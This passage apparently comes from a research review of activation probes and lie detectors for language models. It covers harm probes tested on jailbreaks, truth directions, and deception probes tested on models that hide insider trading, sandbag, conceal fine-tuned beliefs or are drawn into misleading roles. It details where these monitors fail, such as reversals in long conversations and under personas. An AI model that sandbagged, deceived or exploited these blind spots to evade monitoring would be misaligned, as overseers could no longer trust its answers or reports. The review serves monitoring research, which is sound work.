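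These figures are impressive for a method trained without framed prompts, but the experiment lacks an important control. The harmless test prompts were all plain, so a method that detected the framing instead of the harm would have scored just as well. Testing on framed harmless requests would show which of the two the method detects. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic, not as a monitor ready for use.

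*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same weakness of the maximum in conversations about biological and chemical weapons, where legitimate experts use the same terms as attackers. Its probe averages the token scores over windows of 16 tokens and then averages the eight highest windows. Neighbouring windows overlap, so these eight can cover as few as 23 tokens, but one alarming word is no longer enough for a high score. During training, a penalty also discourages isolated peaks in harmless conversations. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall was about 36% higher than with an earlier method that gave high-scoring windows extra weight.

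### Asking the model to classify the request

Ending every prompt with the same instruction can also make prompts from different sources more comparable, much like the closing phrase that helped truth probes in long chats. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed the user's message with a short instruction to begin the reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. A linear probe read the activation at the last token of this instruction, so the model didn't have to answer.

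They tested the idea on 13 collections and three models, always leaving out the collection under test. To find out which part of the instruction mattered, they compared the full instruction with one that named the classes only "A" and "B" and one that just asked the model to read carefully. Each cell below gives the average change in AUROC, then the change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate, both in percentage points and compared with no added text.

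| Added instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | −0.4 / −9.1 | +0.8 / +4.7 | +0.6 / +17.3 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 / −8.4 | +1.2 / +4.2 | +2.7 / +17.6 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 / +19.6 | +0.6 / +4.5 | +3.2 / +24.2 |

Naming the classes improved AUROC in 22 of 27 combinations of model and collection. The gain was largest where the original probe was weakest, which partly explains why Qwen, whose probe was already good, gained little. Meaningless labels improved AUROC about as much as the real names, so the gain can't come from alarming words in the instruction. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, the real names gave clearly higher recall in Llama and Gemma. In Llama, the meaningless labels lowered recall while raising AUROC.

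In Gemma, the added text made the harm directions from different collections more similar. The average cosine between their difference-of-means directions rose from 0.18 without added text to 0.90 with a classification instruction. A direction fitted on all but one collection then had an AUROC of 0.93 on the remaining one, up from 0.74. But any added text, even an unrelated fact about the ocean, raised AUROC by a similar amount, so this effect seems to come from giving every prompt the same ending. In Llama and Qwen, such directions already transferred well without added text.

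On WildJailbreak, a collection made up mostly of jailbreaks, the instruction raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 18% to 43% in Llama, from 12% to 19% in Qwen and from 8% to 35% in Gemma. The probes still missed more than half of the attacks at that rate, even though their AUROC was at least 0.92 without the instruction and at least 0.96 with it. David and Fomin measured recall with thresholds set on the test data, and they don't claim that the improved probe detects harm itself.

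## From one kind of truth or lie to another

A harmful request is still harmful when it is put in an adversarial framing. It is less clear what "Paris is in France", "7 × 8 = 56" and "Peter Pan can fly" have in common inside a language model, although people call all three true. If the model represents them in the same way, a truth probe trained on geography should also work on arithmetic and fiction.

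Researchers disagree about whether a probe trained on one kind of truth or lie works on another. Marks and Tegmark's probes for number comparisons also worked on statements about Spanish translations, which suggests one general truth direction. Azizian and colleagues concluded from failed transfers that each kind of task has its own direction. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) supports the second view. In five models, directions for correct answers to school science questions, biology questions and questions that invite common misconceptions were mostly close to perpendicular, and no pair had a cosine above 0.31. However, ordinary cosines like these can be low even when two probes rank examples alike.

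The two sides also measure different things. Marks and Tegmark gave the model statements to read, while Azizian and colleagues predicted whether the model's own answers were correct. When a model answers wrongly, it often has no better answer, so a probe for wrong answers may detect signs of uncertainty instead of falsehood. Those signs could easily differ between trivia and arithmetic even if truth has the same direction in both.

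### Does failed transfer rule out a general direction?

The argument for many local directions usually runs as follows:

1. If a model had a general truth direction, a probe trained on one kind of truth would find it.
2. A probe along that direction would work on every other kind of truth.
3. Probes trained on one kind of truth often fail on others.
4. So the model has no general truth direction.

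Ying and colleagues reject this inference because training can miss a general direction even when one exists. A probe uses whatever separates the classes in its training data, and the general direction may be only a small part of that.

Suppose an activation has three uncorrelated numbers, each with variance 1. Truth adds 1 to the first number in every statement. It also adds 2 to the second number in statements about geography and 2 to the third in statements about arithmetic. A difference-of-means probe trained on geography has the direction (1, 2, 0). Its AUROC is 0.94 on geography but 0.62 on arithmetic, and its cosine with the arithmetic probe is 0.2. The direction (1, 0, 0) has an AUROC of 0.76 on both, and a probe trained on both kinds of statement has the direction (1, 1, 1), with an AUROC of 0.89 on both.

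A joint probe's success doesn't show that the representation is shared either, because one probe can add up unrelated signals, as with the two directions at 90° earlier. If we remove the first number from this example, geography and arithmetic have nothing in common, but a joint probe still reaches 0.84 on both.

Azizian and colleagues' results are compatible with either picture. A probe trained on all seven of their question sets did only slightly worse than seven specialized probes, and about as well as a probe made by summing the specialized probes' weights. But probes trained on six sets did much worse on the seventh. Even the best combination of the other six directions, found using labels from the seventh set, fell short of a specialized probe. The seventh set therefore has a signal of its own, but it may share a weaker one with the rest, as geography and arithmetic do in the first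 version of the example.

The failure on the seventh set matters more to an operator than the interpretation, because a direction that works everywhere is of little use if finding it requires labeled examples of every kind of question users might ask.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues tested transfer on a wider range of material than earlier studies. They assembled statements of five kinds:

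- definitional, such as the number of sides of a triangle
- empirical, such as the location of Paris
- logical, such as what follows from two premises
- fictional, such as Captain America's real name
- ethical, where the model calls an action wrong or not wrong

Each of the first four sets had about 1,200 statements, half of them false, and the ethical set had 4,000. A language model wrote most of the false statements, using several methods (adding "not", changing a number, substituting a wrong name) so that no single word would mark a falsehood.

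They added two unusual kinds of lie. For sycophantic lies, they first asked Llama-3.3-70B science and mathematics questions to learn its answers. They then asked the same questions again after an invented expert had stated an answer. If the model dropped its original answer for the expert's, they counted the reply as a lie. Each lie had a matching honest case, with the same question and biography, where the expert favoured the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't separate them by detecting agreement.

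For expectation-inverted lies, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user would then expect false statements, so the researchers labelled the true ones as lies.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one dataset | New examples from the same dataset | above 0.95 |
| Definitional statements | Empirical statements | 0.99 |
| Any of the five kinds of truth | The two special kinds of lie | about 0.55 |
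| Expectation-inverted lies | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |
| All datasets together | Each dataset | about as good as the best single probe |

The probes transferred well among all five kinds of truth, not only from definitional to empirical statements. They also worked on some existing tests of deception, but they failed almost completely on the two special kinds of lie, as did truth probes from earlier work.

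The AUROC of 0.28 probably results from the labels. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies learns to give true statements high lie scores, because those statements are labeled as lies. On ordinary statements, it then tends to rank true ones as more deceptive than false ones. Reversing its sign would give an AUROC of 0.72. But probes trained on ordinary statements score about 0.55 on expectation-inverted lies, and they should score far below chance if they detected only literal truth. The activations must also differ in other ways when the model is pretending.

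It is debatable whether a model pretending to be dishonest is lying when it makes a true statement. The sycophantic lies are clearer cases because the model abandons an answer it gave without pressure, so a probe's failure on them is better evidence that truth probes can miss real dishonesty. Ying and colleagues also found that the gap between sycophantic lies and other falsehoods is smaller in base models, which have not had chat training.

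A direction that works everywhere is still possible, as the probe trained on all the datasets shows. In the error bound, λ is small, but training on a single domain fails to find the classifier that makes it small.

### Separating general and specific directions

To find out which truth directions exist, Ying and colleagues removed directions from the activations and checked what remained.

Researchers trained a probe on all domains, deleted its direction from every activation, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. The first five directions worked across domains. The first one's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test about insider trading. After also deleting directions that worked for several domains but not all, they trained a separate probe on each domain. These probes were accurate in their own domain and mostly close to chance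 elsewhere.

Some of the leftover directions may not represent truth. A probe that uses thousands of numbers can exploit small regularities in one dataset, especially after the researchers have removed everything the datasets share. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their model-written statements may contain such regularities.

Their other method, LEACE, deletes everything a linear probe could use to detect truth in one chosen domain. Probes for the other domains, retrained on the altered activations, still worked perfectly on their own data, so truth in those domains must have some representation that it doesn't share with the deleted one. But transfer between the remaining domains became uneven, working well for some pairs and failing completely for others. We would expect this if some truth directions are shared by several domains but not all. Ying and colleagues call this mixture of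 general, partly shared and domain-specific directions a truthfulness spectrum.

They then checked whether the model uses these directions. On Llama-3.1-8B, they paired the correct answer to each of 1,024 factual questions with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They added a truth direction to the model's computation at layer 15 and measured the change in log P(correct) − log P(wrong). Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, making the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07.

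They offer two explanations. The first is that the questions test factual recall, which resembles the data behind most of the specific directions, while the general direction also contains variation related to sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy hurt even more than the general one, which supports this explanation. The second is that the general direction may be only a sum of specific ones, which a probe can read but the model doesn't use in its computation. A monitor could still use such a direction, because it only has to read the activations. Either way, the effects are too small to turn many wrong answers into right ones.

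### Negation and the choice of layer

Levinstein and Herrmann's classifiers did worse than guessing on negated facts. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, explained such failures with two truth directions instead of one. In their account, the activation of a statement is roughly

x = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is an average, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G separates true statements from false ones whether or not they are negated. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P reverses when the statement is negated.

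In statements about cities, the product τ·p is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both sentences when "Australia" replaces "France". So t_P represents whether the city is in the named country. If it is, the affirmative sentence is true and the negated one is false.

The gap between true and false statements is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative sentences and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative sentences has w proportional to t_G + t_P. Its separation on negated sentences is therefore proportional to

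(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_P is longer than t_G, the probe's ranking of negated sentences reverses. If the two have equal length, the ranking is at chance.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that how well a truth probe transfers from affirmative to negated sentences depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on affirmative sentences about cities was nearly perfect on new affirmative sentences from layer 4 onward. But in layers 4 to 10, its AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0, meaning it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both affirmative and negated sentences.

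The share of truth-related variance that each direction explained changed along with this. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 t_G explained more than t_P. These shares roughly track the squared lengths in the formula, so they predict a reversal in the early layers and good transfer in the later ones.

Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues interpret the two-dimensional picture as a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how models represent truth. The picture is still accurate at that layer, and a detector built on it classified realistic lies with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. But an operator who can read a later layer may not need a separate direction for negation.

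A high source AUROC does not rule out this problem, because the affirmative probe scored as well at layer 4 as at layer 20. A developer who picks the earliest layer with near-perfect accuracy, perhaps to save computation, would pick a layer where the probe detects matching names.

### Harder statements and explicit instructions

Even in late layers, the truth direction for simple facts didn't work on statements that take several steps to check. Poulis and colleagues kept the subject the same but used harder statements, such as one saying that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. At layer 25, a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five.

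A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained a usable signal that the old direction mostly missed. But this was still well below the near-perfect score on two cities, so the signal had become weaker or harder to detect with a linear probe. The drop appeared as soon as the lists had three cities. The model can check two cities separately, but longer lists require it to count.

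Arithmetic showed the same pattern. Probes trained on calculations with one operation did worse on two and worse still on three, and probes trained on two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on three. Yet the one-operation probe also classified simple statements about cities, with an average AUROC of 0.96. In this experiment, the number of operations limited transfer more than the subject matter did.

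Poulis and colleagues didn't test whether the models could judge these statements correctly in their output. If a model can't count the German cities before the end of the sentence, its activations contain no verdict for a probe to recover. Harder statements are also longer, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of length and difficulty. All four models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters. Larger models, or models that reason before answering, may handle more steps.

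Asking the model to judge a statement also changed the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with prompts that asked whether the following statement was correct and ended in "Answer:". For simple facts, the truth directions with and without this instruction were almost perpendicular, and some probes did much worse when trained on one format and tested on the other. Directions from differently worded instructions were similar to one another.

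Where the prompt ends matters here, as it did with refusal at the template tokens. When the researchers kept the question but dropped "Answer:", the direction stayed close to that of the bare statement. Replacing the colon with a full stop made little difference. The model is about to give its verdict at the word "Answer", but this position can't be the whole explanation. Prompts that put an unrelated sentence before the statement and ended in "Answer:" shifted the direction less, and they didn't change transfer between tasks the way the instruction did.

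Transfer from arithmetic to simple facts improved with the instruction. Probes trained on two-operation calculations, which had transferred poorly without it, had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts. Transfer to the harder counting tasks remained poor with every instruction.

### From false statements to deception

Deception is harder to probe for than truth, because a false answer can be an honest mistake and a misleading answer can be literally true. Whether an answer is deceptive depends on what the model represents as true and on its goal in answering.

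Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organization Apollo Research reported the best-known favourable result in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B simple factual statements, cut off before the end and paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive. They trained a logistic-regression probe on the activations from the statements to distinguish the two kinds of instruction. To score a response, they averaged the probe's scores over its tokens.

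The test scenarios looked quite different from the training data. In one, the model acted as a trader and could hide its use of inside information. In another, it deliberately underperformed on some questions, which researchers call sandbagging. The probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses.

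In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) corrected the recall figure to 73.2%. They had repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold. The discrepancy doesn't affect the AUROCs.

A cross-dataset test from August 2026 found much weaker transfer. It covered five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and three of Apollo's datasets: role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. Probes had average AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from their own dataset. Across datasets, the average was 0.468, and 11 of the 30 transfers were below 0.5. Probes trained on role-play did worst on sandbagging, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273.

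The test's author cautions that these results don't refute Apollo's, because the test did not include the 70-billion-parameter model. The small models also read responses written by the large model, so they weren't lying themselves. Each probe was trained on a single deception dataset, whereas Apollo paired the same statements with contrasting instructions. The data format is another likely cause, because the role-play responses are free dialogue and the sandbagging responses are answers to multiple-choice questions. Even the smallest model's probe separated the sandbagging classes almost perfectly, which makes a shortcut in that dataset plausible.

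The extreme reversal also depends on the details of the probe. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.606 for the same transfer from role-play to sandbagging in Llama-3.1-8B, using a different layer and different preprocessing. The five-model test got 0.157. An AUROC of 0.606 is still poor, but it isn't a reversal because it is above the chance level of 0.5.

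Yoo and Skapars also showed that a direction learned from role-play can do much better. They computed the 100 perpendicular directions along which the role-play activations varied most. They used labelled examples from the target to choose a small subset of these directions, but fitted the probe's weights on role-play alone. They then tested the probe on target examples they had not used to choose the directions.

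| Target | Ordinary role-play probe | Role-play probe on chosen directions | Probe trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding insider trading in a report | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

This is strong evidence that a probe can fail to transfer even when a common direction exists. Role-play contained most of what a probe needed to detect sandbagging, but ordinary training gave more weight to features that didn't transfer. The directions that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations. Because directions were selected using target labels, the table shows what is possible in principle, not what an operator can achieve without those labels.

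*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) likewise attributes the failures to narrow training data. Probes on Google's Gemma 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 27 billion parameters, had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data but dropped sharply when the style of the text changed. Probes trained on varied styles averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they hadn't seen, so the signal was still present after the style changed.

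The paper also rejects the idea that a single direction encodes deception, since one dimension gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80 and recovering the signal took at least five. But a linear probe with an AUROC of 0.998 does separate the classes in a given dataset along a single direction, so a more plausible reading is that many weak features contribute and a good probe adds them up. That would help explain why probes trained on different kinds of deception weight the features differently and transfer badly.

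Model size probably explains some of the gap between Apollo's results and those on small models. Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors, including an Apollo-style probe, on 31 models ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The models lied about trivia because a prompt told or pressured them to. All four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between capability and accuracy.

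But the improvement on prompted lies about trivia didn't carry over to other lies. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter models to hide specific beliefs or behaviours. One version assumed that the user was a woman, used that assumption when translating, and denied knowing the user's gender when asked. They kept only responses where the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. On these models, the Apollo-style probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was 0.52, compared with 0.85 on prompted trivia lies.

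The researchers trained a new probe for every model, so an outdated direction can't explain the drop. Fine-tuning isn't the main cause either, at least for the gender secret, because the Apollo-style probe was still near chance when a prompt produced the same behaviour without fine-tuning. Denying knowledge is apparently too different from giving a false answer for the probe to detect both. The threshold also contributed to the drop, since the AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75.

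*Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) concludes that, because deception takes many forms, developers should match probes to the threats they care about instead of looking for one universal detector.

### Fine-tuned lie detectors

If linear probes are too weak to capture a general concept of lying, a more flexible classifier should do better. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* by fine-tuning whole language models to detect their own lies. Fine-tuning can change how a model processes a conversation, so the detector isn't limited to one direction in fixed activations.

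They built 12 settings in which models lie, including sycophancy, sandbagging, role-play and false explanations of how the model reached an answer. For each question, they first recorded what the model said without pressure and then checked whether it contradicted that answer under pressure. This gave about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. They trained Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" with a single letter, using about 5,000 examples per run from half of the lie types.

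The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely above what the same models achieved when simply asked. Neither more training nor combining more datasets closed the gap.

Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories did. A detector trained on models that denied being able to read pictures made of text characters also worked on models that deliberately played bad chess, since both involve a claimed inability. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play. The bias toward local features that hampers linear probes therefore also appears in a much more flexible classifier.

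A general lie detector may still be possible. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when prompted, with no training on lies. Some of the settings make this easy because the conversation contains an instruction to lie. But the comparison suggests that the fine-tuned detectors failed to generalize more because their training data was narrow than because they lacked information.

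The labels are also a problem, because a detector can't learn a common concept of lying from examples that don't all involve lies. When a stronger model reviewed the labels with full information, it changed about a quarter of them. Many apparent cases of sycophancy turned out to be random variation, where the tested model would sometimes have changed its answer anyway.

Hopkins and colleagues suggest two more reasons why some examples may not be lies in the relevant sense. A model that follows a hint and then gives a different reason for its answer may have no access to the real cause, so it would not be concealing it. And a model that plays a company spokesman may represent the company's version of events as true while playing the part. A detector trained on this kind of role-play would learn to recognize the change of role.

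## Instructions, role play and long conversations

A model playing a company spokesman may stay in that role for a whole conversation, and every turn adds text that affects later activations. Poulis and colleagues found that an instruction to judge a statement changes the truth direction, and Ying and colleagues' truth probes mostly failed on a model pretending to be dishonest. Earlier text in a conversation can have similar effects, and it sometimes reverses a truth probe's ranking on one topic while barely affecting others.

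### One added sentence

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested a very small change of context by placing one or more premises before a statement and measuring how a truth probe's output for the statement changed. For example, the premise that December falls in New York's winter came before the statement "In New York, days are shortest in December", which follows from it. The prompt labeled each premise as correct or incorrect.

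They distinguished three kinds of belief that the probe might detect:

- A prior belief ignores the premise, so adding it should change nothing.
- A conditional belief takes the prompt at its word. A supporting premise should make the statement more probable if the prompt calls it correct, but not if the prompt calls it incorrect.
- A marginal belief relies on the model's own view of the premise, so it shouldn't matter what the prompt calls it.

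The results didn't fit any of these exactly. In Llama 2 7B, a logistic-regression probe trained without premises was tested on answers to school science questions. It gave answers that the premises supported an average probability of 0.75 when the prompt affirmed the premises and 0.61 when it denied them. For answers they contradicted, the averages were 0.25 and 0.39. Denying the premises therefore weakened their effect without reversing it, which puts the result between a conditional and a marginal belief.

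Irrelevant text changed the probe's output almost as much as the real premises did, 0.89 times as much for random characters and 0.85 times as much for unrelated premises. Training the probe with premises in place reduced these figures to 0.43 and 0.56. Schouten and colleagues concluded that the outputs were too incoherent to justify calling them the model's beliefs. The models had only 7 or 13 billion parameters, and newer models may be more coherent.

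However, the model seems to use these directions. Pushing the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" in Llama 2 13B lowered the probability of supported answers by up to ten percentage points and raised the probability of contradicted answers.

### Opposite day

A study from January 2026 followed truth directions through whole conversations, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. The researchers used yes/no questions, half of which had "yes" as the true answer. They added each question to the conversation as a user message, followed by an answer in the model's turn, and a logistic-regression probe scored the activation at the answer. They summarized the scores as a margin:

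margin = average score of true answers − average score of false answers

If a probe's scores average 3 for true answers and −2 for false ones, the margin between them is 5. If a conversation changes these averages to −1 and 2, the margin is −3, and the probe tends to rank false answers above true ones. Like AUROC, the margin doesn't show whether the old threshold still works.

In the first test, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. In the model's scripted replies, all Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and the Earth is larger than the sun. After a few such turns, a direction fitted on ordinary prompts had a negative margin. The model's own accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. A direction for ethical judgements also reversed, and both reversals occurred in Qwen3 14B too.

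The training data can explain this reversal. In ordinary prompts, the true answer is usually also the one the model would give, so a probe trained on them can learn either property. On opposite day the two answers differ, and a probe that relies mostly on what the model would say ranks false answers above true ones. The earlier harm probe failed in the same way when its rudeness cue reversed.

To fix the probe, the researchers added opposite-day prompts to its training data, with labels that still followed the facts. The model's likely answer then no longer predicts the label, so the new probe has to rely on something else. If the likely answer were the only misleading cue, the new probe should also work in other conversations.

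### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

The repaired direction still failed in longer conversations. One conversation was about whether the model is conscious. In another, about chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions), the model reinforced misleading ideas. After each conversation, the margin generally stayed positive on general questions but became negative on questions about the conversation's topic.

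The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The table gives the share it answered correctly.

| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

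The original direction, fitted without opposite-day prompts, gave similar results, so the repair made little difference here. The choice of layer also mattered little among layers where the probe could classify general facts. In the consciousness conversation, scores also fell somewhat for both true and false answers, so a fixed threshold would have caused errors even without the reversal.

Contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised method, did worse. It looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. The researchers ran it 100 times and kept the 70 directions that classified at least 90% of held-out general questions correctly. After a conversation, many of these directions did worse than chance even on general questions.

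Replaying a script, even one written by another model, reversed the direction in much the same way as a conversation the model generated itself. The role the text gave the model mattered more than who wrote the text. When two copies of the model argued about whether they were conscious, the factuality scores flipped back and forth as the model took each side.

Stories changed the scores much less than the conversations did. When the model's turn contained a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, the scores hardly changed. A story about a language model with the same name as the model becoming conscious changed them somewhat more. So false content alone isn't enough to reverse the direction. It seems to matter whether the model presents that content as its own view or as fiction.

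The reversals were somewhat weaker in the smaller, 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion version showed little reliable change, possibly because it makes less use of long contexts. The results from Qwen3 14B don't show whether the topic-specific reversals occur in other model families, because the model answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even without a conversation.

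### Did the model's belief change?

It is tempting to conclude that the chakra conversation changed what the model believes:

1. With no earlier text, answers that the model believes score higher along the factuality direction than answers it rejects.
2. After the conversation, false answers about chakras score higher than true ones.
3. The direction has the same meaning before and after the conversation.
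4. So the model now believes the false answers.

The third premise is the doubtful one. The direction may represent what is true from the standpoint of the role the model is playing, rather than what the model believes. With no earlier text, that role is an assistant who usually gives correct answers, so both readings predict the same scores. The argument between two copies favours the role reading, because the scores reversed whenever the model changed sides, which would be odd if they tracked a belief. The researchers also prefer this reading, and the replayed scripts fit it, since a script can give the model a role no matter who wrote it.

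But the repaired direction can't simply represent what the role would say, because the researchers fitted it to rank true answers higher even on opposite day, when the model usually gives false ones. One possible explanation is that a person playing opposite day knows the right answer and says the reverse, while the role in the chakra conversation endorses the false claims. Opposite-day examples train a probe to separate what a speaker knows from what the speaker says, but not to handle a speaker whose own view is wrong.

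A steering experiment also counts against the third premise. The researchers fitted a different direction, at the token just before the answer, to predict whether the model would say "yes" or "no". Adding it to the activations made "yes" more likely with no earlier text, but after the chakra conversation it made "no" more likely. In the consciousness conversation, its effect stayed roughly the same. So a fixed direction can have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, although this experiment doesn't show that the factuality direction does.

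The labels could also explain the negative margins on the questions about consciousness. Whether a language model has experiences is disputed, so an answer that the researchers labelled factual may not be factual. A negative margin could then mean that the model had changed its position on an open question. This explanation is much weaker for the chakra conversation, where the direction reversed and the model's accuracy fell to zero, because claims about energy centres in the body conflict with ordinary anatomy. It is also weak for the opposite-day questions about the sun and the Earth, whose answers aren't open to dispute.

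The true answers about chakras may also remain separable from the false ones along some other direction. The researchers fitted their factuality directions on general questions, with or without the opposite-day prompt. Retraining a probe on labelled answers from several long conversations and testing it on a new one would show whether a usable signal remains. By the earlier impossibility argument, unlabelled activations can't settle this.

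### Prompted personas

A short instruction to play a character seems to affect truth directions less. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin. They scored false statements that the persona would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and compared them with false statements on the same topics that the persona would have rejected. If the persona's beliefs had replaced the model's, the first group should have scored like true statements.

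When a system prompt described the persona, the model gave the character's identity in every test. For all 15 personas, statements the persona believed scored slightly higher than those it rejected, but their scores didn't move into the range of true statements.

The model's behaviour when challenged fits this. Even after fine-tuning on a persona's answers, the model defended only 14% of the period's false beliefs when a user questioned them, and it defended fewer when only a prompt set the persona. It often withdrew the claim while staying in character.

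These results seem to conflict with those from the chakra conversation. A prompt to play Darwin makes the pretence explicit, as a story does, while the chakra conversation draws the model into a role that is never stated. This difference would explain both sets of results, but the experiments also used different models, and Sturgeon and colleagues mostly scored statements in the user's turn instead of the model's own answers. The layer also matters, since their probe, which they trained on plain text, still had an AUROC of 0.92 in chat format at layer 56 but was at chance at layers 24 to 30.

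von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested probes on the model's own answers. They defined a lie as an answer that contradicts the model's default belief, meaning what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. By this definition, a model that plays a flat-earther and calls the Earth flat is lying, even if the answer is sincere for the character. The definition avoids the question of what the model believes while in character. Von Klinski and colleagues justify it by the risk to users, who see the same false claim either way.

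The true answers came from the ordinary assistant, and the false answers came from 15 personas, including a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. In the first test, each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it. A probe can do well on this test just by recognizing the persona prompt, because every answer after such a prompt is false. In the second test, both answers followed the persona prompt. In Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC of Apollo's instruction-trained deception probe fell from 0.862 in the first test to 0.438 in the second. A probe that reads the model's reply to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

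The follow-up probe reached 0.991 when the researchers placed both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, so moving an answer to a prompt that didn't produce it isn't enough to explain these drops. After a persona prompt, the true answer is less likely than the false one and doesn't comply with the prompt. A probe that has learned to treat likely or compliant answers as honest will therefore rank such pairs backwards. In a separate test, where the correct answer to a sum broke a formatting rule and a wrong answer complied with it, nearly all the earlier probes scored below chance on Llama.

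The researchers' remedy was similar to the opposite-day repair. They added training examples in which the system prompt tells the model to answer a simple question wrongly, such as whether oxygen has the symbol O, and labelled each answer by whether it was factually correct. The table compares this probe with an earlier one trained on similar factual statements but without these examples. "Own prompt" refers to the first test and "persona prompt" to the second.

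| Model | Without forced wrong answers: own / persona prompt | With forced wrong answers: own / persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.899 / 0.885 | 0.980 / 0.976 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.735 / 0.668 | 0.945 / 0.900 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.672 / 0.215 | 0.964 / 0.988 |

The better probe was also trained on statements about chemical symbols, but on Llama a version trained without them did equally well, so the forced wrong answers probably account for the gain.

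On Gemma 3 27B, training against misleading instructions worked well for prompted personas but didn't prevent reversals in long conversations. This counts against the idea that such training fails whenever the role's view is false, since a flat-earther's view is false too. Whether the role is announced, or how long the conversation has gone on, may matter more. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges, and note that models often drift into harmful personas over many turns.

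Fiction was the hardest case for their probe. On Gemma 3 27B, its AUROC after the wizard's prompt was only 0.693. The researchers suggest that the training data contains so much text about these fictional worlds that models entangle facts about them with facts about the real world. In the January study, a story in the context hardly affected the factuality direction, so a probe may behave quite differently when the model answers as a character than when the story is only in its context.

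### Testing a probe inside a conversation

An operator could check a truth probe during a conversation by adding a few questions with known answers to a copy of the text. After the chakra conversation, the probe would probably pass on general questions, because the margin on general facts was still positive. But on claims about chakras, it would tend to score the model's false statements as factual and the true alternatives as false, so a monitor for lies would fail on the topic where the model was misleading the user. The check therefore needs questions about the topic of the conversation, with independently established answers.

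Each conversation needs its own set of these questions, which take work to prepare, so the January study covered only a small number of conversations. An operator with thousands of conversations a day can't write a set for each, but could test the probe in advance on topics where users tend to draw the model into false claims, such as alternative medicine.

Asking the model to review the conversation takes less work, but it didn't fully work. The researchers added a final exchange to the chakra conversation, in which the user revealed that it was an evaluation and the model criticized its earlier replies. The margin on chakra questions recovered substantially but didn't become positive, and the margin on general questions got worse. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens's closing phrase worked better in conversations that had moved on to small talk after a false statement, where the model had no continuing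 reason to defend the statement.

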